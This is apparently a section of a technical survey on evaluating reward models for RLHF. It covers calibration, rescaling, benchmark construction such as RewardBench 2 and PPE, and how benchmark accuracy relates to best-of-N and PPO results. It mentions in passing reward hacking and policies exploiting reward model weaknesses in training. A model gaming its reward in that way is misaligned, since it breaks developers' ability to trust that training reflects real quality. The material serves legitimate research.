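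An early experiment showed that accuracy and calibration can move in different directions. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) translated prompts, responses or both into French, Spanish and German to test a small reward model trained on English summaries.

| Test pairs | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts and responses | 72.3% | 14.5% |
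| Translated prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Translated responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts made the model slightly less accurate but better calibrated. Translating the responses made both accuracy and calibration worse. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence fell only from about 87% on the English pairs to about 86% on the translated responses, while its accuracy dropped by 6.6 points.

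LeVine and colleagues also replaced, inserted or deleted random words in the responses. With a few changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and ECE rose. With many changes, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on the original text, though much less accurate. The model dates from 2023, but the result shows that a low ECE on unfamiliar responses does not mean the reward model can still rank them.

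### What rescaling can repair

The earlier correction for scale errors multiplies all reward gaps by the single number that minimizes log-loss on held-out pairs. This is equivalent to temperature scaling, a standard method for classifiers. A multiplier of 0.5 fully corrects the model with doubled gaps. The method can't improve the model with the right order and 75% confidence on every pair, because a single multiplier changes all its gaps equally and 75% is already the best common confidence.

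Multiplying rewards by a positive constant cannot change the order of two responses. *Safety-Flag* (2026) shows the same limit in language models that moderate content. Temperature scaling reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but it did not change their false-alarm rates, their miss rates or the ranking of items by confidence.

Developers can also fit a more flexible curve from reward gaps to preference probabilities, such as the non-decreasing step function produced by isotonic regression. This can correct distortions that a multiplier cannot, but it may give probabilities for A against B, B against C and A against C that no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce. In that case, the adjusted probabilities are useful for judging single comparisons but do not supply a reward for policy training.

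Afsharrad and colleagues tested a different correction. They froze three reward models trained with other losses and fitted only the thresholds that convert reward gaps into strength ratings. On 448 test pairs, the best of these models predicted the exact rating 16.1% of the time, compared with 29.7% for the model that learned its thresholds during training. They conclude that fitting thresholds after training cannot recover what joint training learns. But they did not fit a multiplier for the gaps, so some of the difference may come from a scale error that rescaling would fix.

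A single multiplier also works well only if the scale error is similar for all prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the right adjustment may differ between, for example, coding questions and creative writing. Suppose the true gap is always 1, but the model's gap is 2 on coding pairs and 0.5 on writing pairs. If the two are equally common, the best single multiplier is about 0.60, which changes the gaps to 1.21 and 0.30. Average excess log-loss falls from 0.054 to 0.028 nats, but on the writing pairs it doubles, from 0.026 to 0.052. Fitting a separate multiplier for each kind of prompt would fix this, if the developer has enough held-out pairs of each kind.

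The guide also warns that an adjustment becomes outdated as policy training changes the responses. The experiment with translated responses suggests how this could happen. A multiplier that lowered the model's confidence to 72% on the English pairs would still leave it overconfident by roughly 6 points on the translated pairs.

Rescaling is least useful for errors on responses that rarely appear in the held-out pairs. In the earlier problem with responses A, B and C, the model overrated C, which appeared in one comparison per thousand. The model's ECE is only 0.07 points and the best multiplier is 0.99, so C keeps the highest score. With a KL penalty, rescaling has the same effect as changing β, so the highest average true reward this model can reach is still 0.76, compared with nearly 1 for a model with the correct scores.

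## Benchmark accuracy compared with results in use

Benchmark accuracy predicts fairly well how well a reward model picks among a fixed policy's responses, but it predicts the outcome of reinforcement learning much less well. *RewardBench 2* reports a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy and performance in best-of-16 sampling across 113 reward models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, and the rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4.

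### What a benchmark score is an average over

A benchmark's designers set its comparison distribution by choosing which prompts and responses to include and which response counts as correct. These choices determine which errors lower the score.

The original RewardBench reused prompts from existing evaluations, and such prompts can end up in training data. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the makers of the Skywork preference dataset removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench's prompts. A reward model trained on the earlier version of the dataset is therefore scored partly on prompts that overlap with its training data.

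About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unpublished messages from chatbot users. Its designers checked all prompts for overlap with twenty common evaluations and kept 1,865 of about 3,000 candidates. Most responses come from a pool of 20 language models. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response wrong | How the designers fixed the label |
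|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | A factual error | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It breaks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program checked the constraint |
| Maths | 183 | A wrong answer | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | It complies with a request that it should refuse | A language model applied rubrics, then a manual check |
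| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different question | The wrong responses answer a rewritten prompt |
| Ties | 102 | It is wrong where several answers are right | Manual check |

Requiring agreement removed about 30% of the factuality items, probably the less clear-cut ones. Filters like this remove pairs with small true gaps, so the best possible accuracy is close to 100%. In contrast, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built the human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) from 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. The most accurate reward model matched 66.6% of the votes, and an ensemble of language models acting as judges matched 68.6%. Individual votes are noisy, so these figures may be closer to the best possible accuracy than they look.

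Benchmark accuracy also depends on how the wrong responses were produced. RewardBench 2 reports that reward models detected factual errors more easily when a language model had been asked to make them than when they occurred naturally. A policy in training makes natural errors, so a benchmark full of requested ones would overstate accuracy in use. A second part of PPE avoids this by taking 32 ordinary responses to each prompt from the same language model and checking them against known answers.

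Reward models also tend to favour responses from the language model they started from. In a test with 977 prompts, they ranked such responses higher than other reward models did. A benchmark whose correct responses mostly came from one model family would therefore favour reward models from that family, which is one reason to collect responses from a wide pool of models.

The overall RewardBench 2 score gives each domain equal weight, so one Ties prompt counts almost as much as five Focus prompts. Ties is the only domain where the size of the reward gaps matters, because part of its score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Multiplying all rewards by 5 would not change the result, so even the Ties score does not measure errors in overall scale.

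### Why one-in-four accuracy is lower

Random guessing is right half the time in a pairwise test, but only a quarter of the time when one of four responses is correct, because the correct response has to beat all three others. The table shows how the two accuracies are related if the four scores are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, and the correct response has a higher mean score than the others.

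| Pairwise accuracy | One-in-four accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 47% |
| 80% | 61% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 95% | 88% |

One-in-four accuracy depends on both pairwise accuracy and how the errors are spread over the prompts. If pairwise accuracy is 90%, one-in-four accuracy is 90% when the errors all fall on the same tenth of the prompts, and 70% when no prompt has more than one error.

Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, and the format explains part of this drop. One reward model that RewardBench 2's designers trained scored 76.2% on RewardBench and 55.5% on RewardBench 2. The normal calculation turns 76.2% into 55%, so the format alone could account for the difference. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a published model, scored 95.0% and 76.5%. The calculation predicts 88% for it, so the remaining gap of about 12 points could come from harder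 prompts or from tuning to the older benchmark. The designers also suspect such tuning, because scores on the two benchmarks agree less closely for published models than for their own.

Scores reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable across papers. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each RewardBench 2 item into three pairs and uses only the maths and safety domains. Its figures should be higher than the same models' official scores, which are based on picking the best of four responses.

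### Selecting from an unchanged policy

RewardBench 2 tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven evaluations, which covered maths, code, reasoning, factual questions, instruction following and chat. Each reward model picked the response it scored highest and was judged on the quality of its picks. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their overall benchmark scores. Factuality was the most predictive benchmark domain, and the maths domain was especially informative about results in maths and coding.

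The designers chose a fairly weak language model because, when they tried stronger ones, most of the 16 responses were already correct and the choice of reward model made less difference. A developer with a strong policy may therefore find a weaker relationship than 0.87.

There are two good reasons to expect a reward model's accuracy to predict its results in best-of-N selection better than its results in training. First, the responses that best-of-N sampling selects stay fairly close to the policy's usual ones. The KL divergence from the original policy is about log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5 nats for N = 405. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses this formula to set N. Second, selection depends only on the order of the scores, whereas their scale and variance can also affect training.

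Mistakes also accumulate in reinforcement learning but not in best-of-N selection. If best-of-16 picks a bad response to one prompt, the other prompts are unaffected. In reinforcement learning, an update that reinforces a bad response makes the policy produce it more often, which gives later updates more chances to reinforce it again. The update can also change responses to other prompts, because the policy uses the same parameters for all of them. Wen and colleagues likewise found a stronger correlation for best-of-N than for PPO, which they attribute to best-of-N being more localized and stable.

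This advantage shrinks as N grows, since a larger sample is more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates. On a coding benchmark, Frick and colleagues found that many reward models picked worse responses as the sample grew towards 32. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* compared three reward models with N up to 405. Of the three, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave its selections the highest scores, but those selections had the lowest gold reward.

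### Training that moves the policy

Shang and colleagues trained policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters using RLOO, a policy-gradient method. They used ArmoRM as the gold reward and averaged three runs for each combination of policy and reward model. They measured accuracy on the prompts they used for training, so a mismatch between prompts cannot explain the weak correlation. They found similar trends when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 and when a GPT model judged the policies.

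Their explanation is that accuracy counts all misordered pairs equally, but some misorderings affect policy training more than others. Training mainly raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average. If two bad responses both score below that average, their order hardly matters, because training makes both less likely.

Some reward model errors can speed up training. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy initially produces the mediocre response far more often than the best one. Training on the true rewards concentrates the policy on the mediocre response at first, and the gradient there almost vanishes. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the policy moves straight towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that, for policies with a separate logit for each response,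 the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

They also tested a modified accuracy, which does not count an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the training result better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. Their theory therefore explains only part of the difference between accuracy and usefulness.

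RewardBench 2 trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, using 17 reward models. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu lineage, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu lineage, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu lineage, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
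| Llama Instruct lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark scores of the nine reward models in the first row span almost 19 points, but the results after PPO were nearly the same. The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and made the best selections, but they improved the policy little. Llama Instruct and Tulu share a pretrained base model and differ only in their later training.

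The clearest evidence for an effect of lineage comes from two reward models, one started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and the other from Llama Instruct, trained with the same preference data, learning rate and number of epochs. The Llama-based model scored higher on the benchmark (72.9 to 67.9) and in best-of-16 sampling (56.4 to 53.8), but the policy trained with it scored 54.5, while the policy trained with the Tulu-based model scored 60.4.

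It is less clear why lineage matters, though the scale of the scores could be involved. The gap remained when RewardBench 2 lowered the penalty's weight from 0.05 to 0.0325, but this has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying the scores by only about 1.5. If lineage matters in general, it may also have weakened the correlations that Shang and colleagues found, since they used the same 13 reward models for policies from three model families. RewardBench 2 advises developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of using the published reward model directly.

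Reward models that write out a judgement before choosing can also have similar accuracy but opposite effects in training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models whose scores differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with one kept improving, while a policy trained with the other collapsed. The reward model used to train the policy that collapsed had more often chosen the right response for a reason that did not match a reference explanation. Because the comparison covers only two models, it cannot establish that the mismatched reasons caused the collapse.

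### Human preference after training

Frick and colleagues tested how well measures of a reward model predict people's preferences among policies trained with it. They used nine reward models to build separate training datasets for the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen response, and one drawn at random from the ranking became the rejected response. They trained a policy on each dataset with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to preference pairs without further sampling. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the trained policies and three unmodified models.

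The resulting ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216. On the Elo scale that Chatbot Arena uses, this means the best policy would beat the worst about 56% of the time. The policies started from a model rated 1178, and four of the nine reward models produced policies with slightly lower ratings.

Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor of these ratings. A reward model can also rank whole chatbots by how often it prefers each one's responses, but agreement between this ranking and the human one had almost no correlation with the ratings. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them, though Frick and colleagues had deliberately chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, and a narrow range of scores makes any relationship harder to detect.

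A reward model's accuracy in its weakest domains correlated more strongly with the human ratings than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues put the accuracies in six domains, such as maths and coding, on a common scale and compared different ways of combining them. The correlation was highest, at 0.80, when they used a value near the bottom of each model's range. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain during training. In this experiment, however, the policy could not find new errors to exploit, because its training data were fixed in advance. A weak domain would instead have harmed the policy by adding bad preference pairs to those data.

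With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.96. Frick and colleagues compared many measures and domains, so the best correlation is probably somewhat too high. It is plausible that scores on the weakest domains predict results better than average scores do, but this needs a larger test. The experiment is closer to best-of-16 sampling than to PPO, since the reward models scored only responses from the original policy. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that other training methods may require different qualities in a reward model.

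### How far correlations across models can be trusted

The correlation between benchmark scores and results in use can depend on which reward models are included. Across all 17 PPO runs in RewardBench 2, the correlation between the benchmark score and the trained policy's performance is 0.72. Without the three reward models trained on flipped labels, it is −0.72. The benchmark clearly identifies very bad reward models, but among the other 14, the effect of lineage reverses the relationship.

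Even with a correlation of 0.87, benchmark scores are a poor guide to which of two similar models will give better results. If benchmark scores and best-of-16 results follow a joint normal distribution with this correlation, the higher-scoring of two reward models gives the better result 89% of the time when their scores are one standard deviation apart, but only 55% of the time when they are a tenth of a standard deviation apart. With a correlation of 0.4, the figures are 62% and 51%.

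Several RewardBench 2 domains are small, so the overall score of a typical strong model has a standard error of about 1.2 points. A lead of one or two points could easily be sampling noise.

A benchmark can look more predictive than it is when it is tested on too few reward models. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) calls its benchmark for writing tasks highly predictive because the benchmark's ranking of reward models matched their results in reinforcement learning. But the comparison includes only two reward models that were used to train policies by the same method, and a random ranking would put two models in the right order half the time.

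A benchmark can also correlate well with results because both use the same definition of quality. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs in which the chosen response follows criteria specific to one user and the rejected response avoids them. They report that their benchmark correlates more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than earlier personalized benchmarks do. But they also judged those results by user-specific criteria, so the finding may not extend to other goals. The paired responses also differ in helpfulness, not only in how well they suit the user. Human raters gave the chosen responses average helpfulness scores of 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5, and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55.

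Published reward models differ in size, base model, training data and loss function at once. A larger base model might improve both benchmark accuracy and selection, which would make the two correlate even if raising accuracy in some other way did not improve selection. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one factor at a time, as in the comparison of the Tulu-based and Llama-based reward models.

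Benchmark pairs differ from the policy's own responses. A developer can partly correct for this by sampling pairs from the policy during training and asking annotators to compare them. With 1,000 new labels, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. That is precise enough to detect a fall to chance level, as happened with implicit reward models when the wording changed, but not to choose between two reward models of similar quality.
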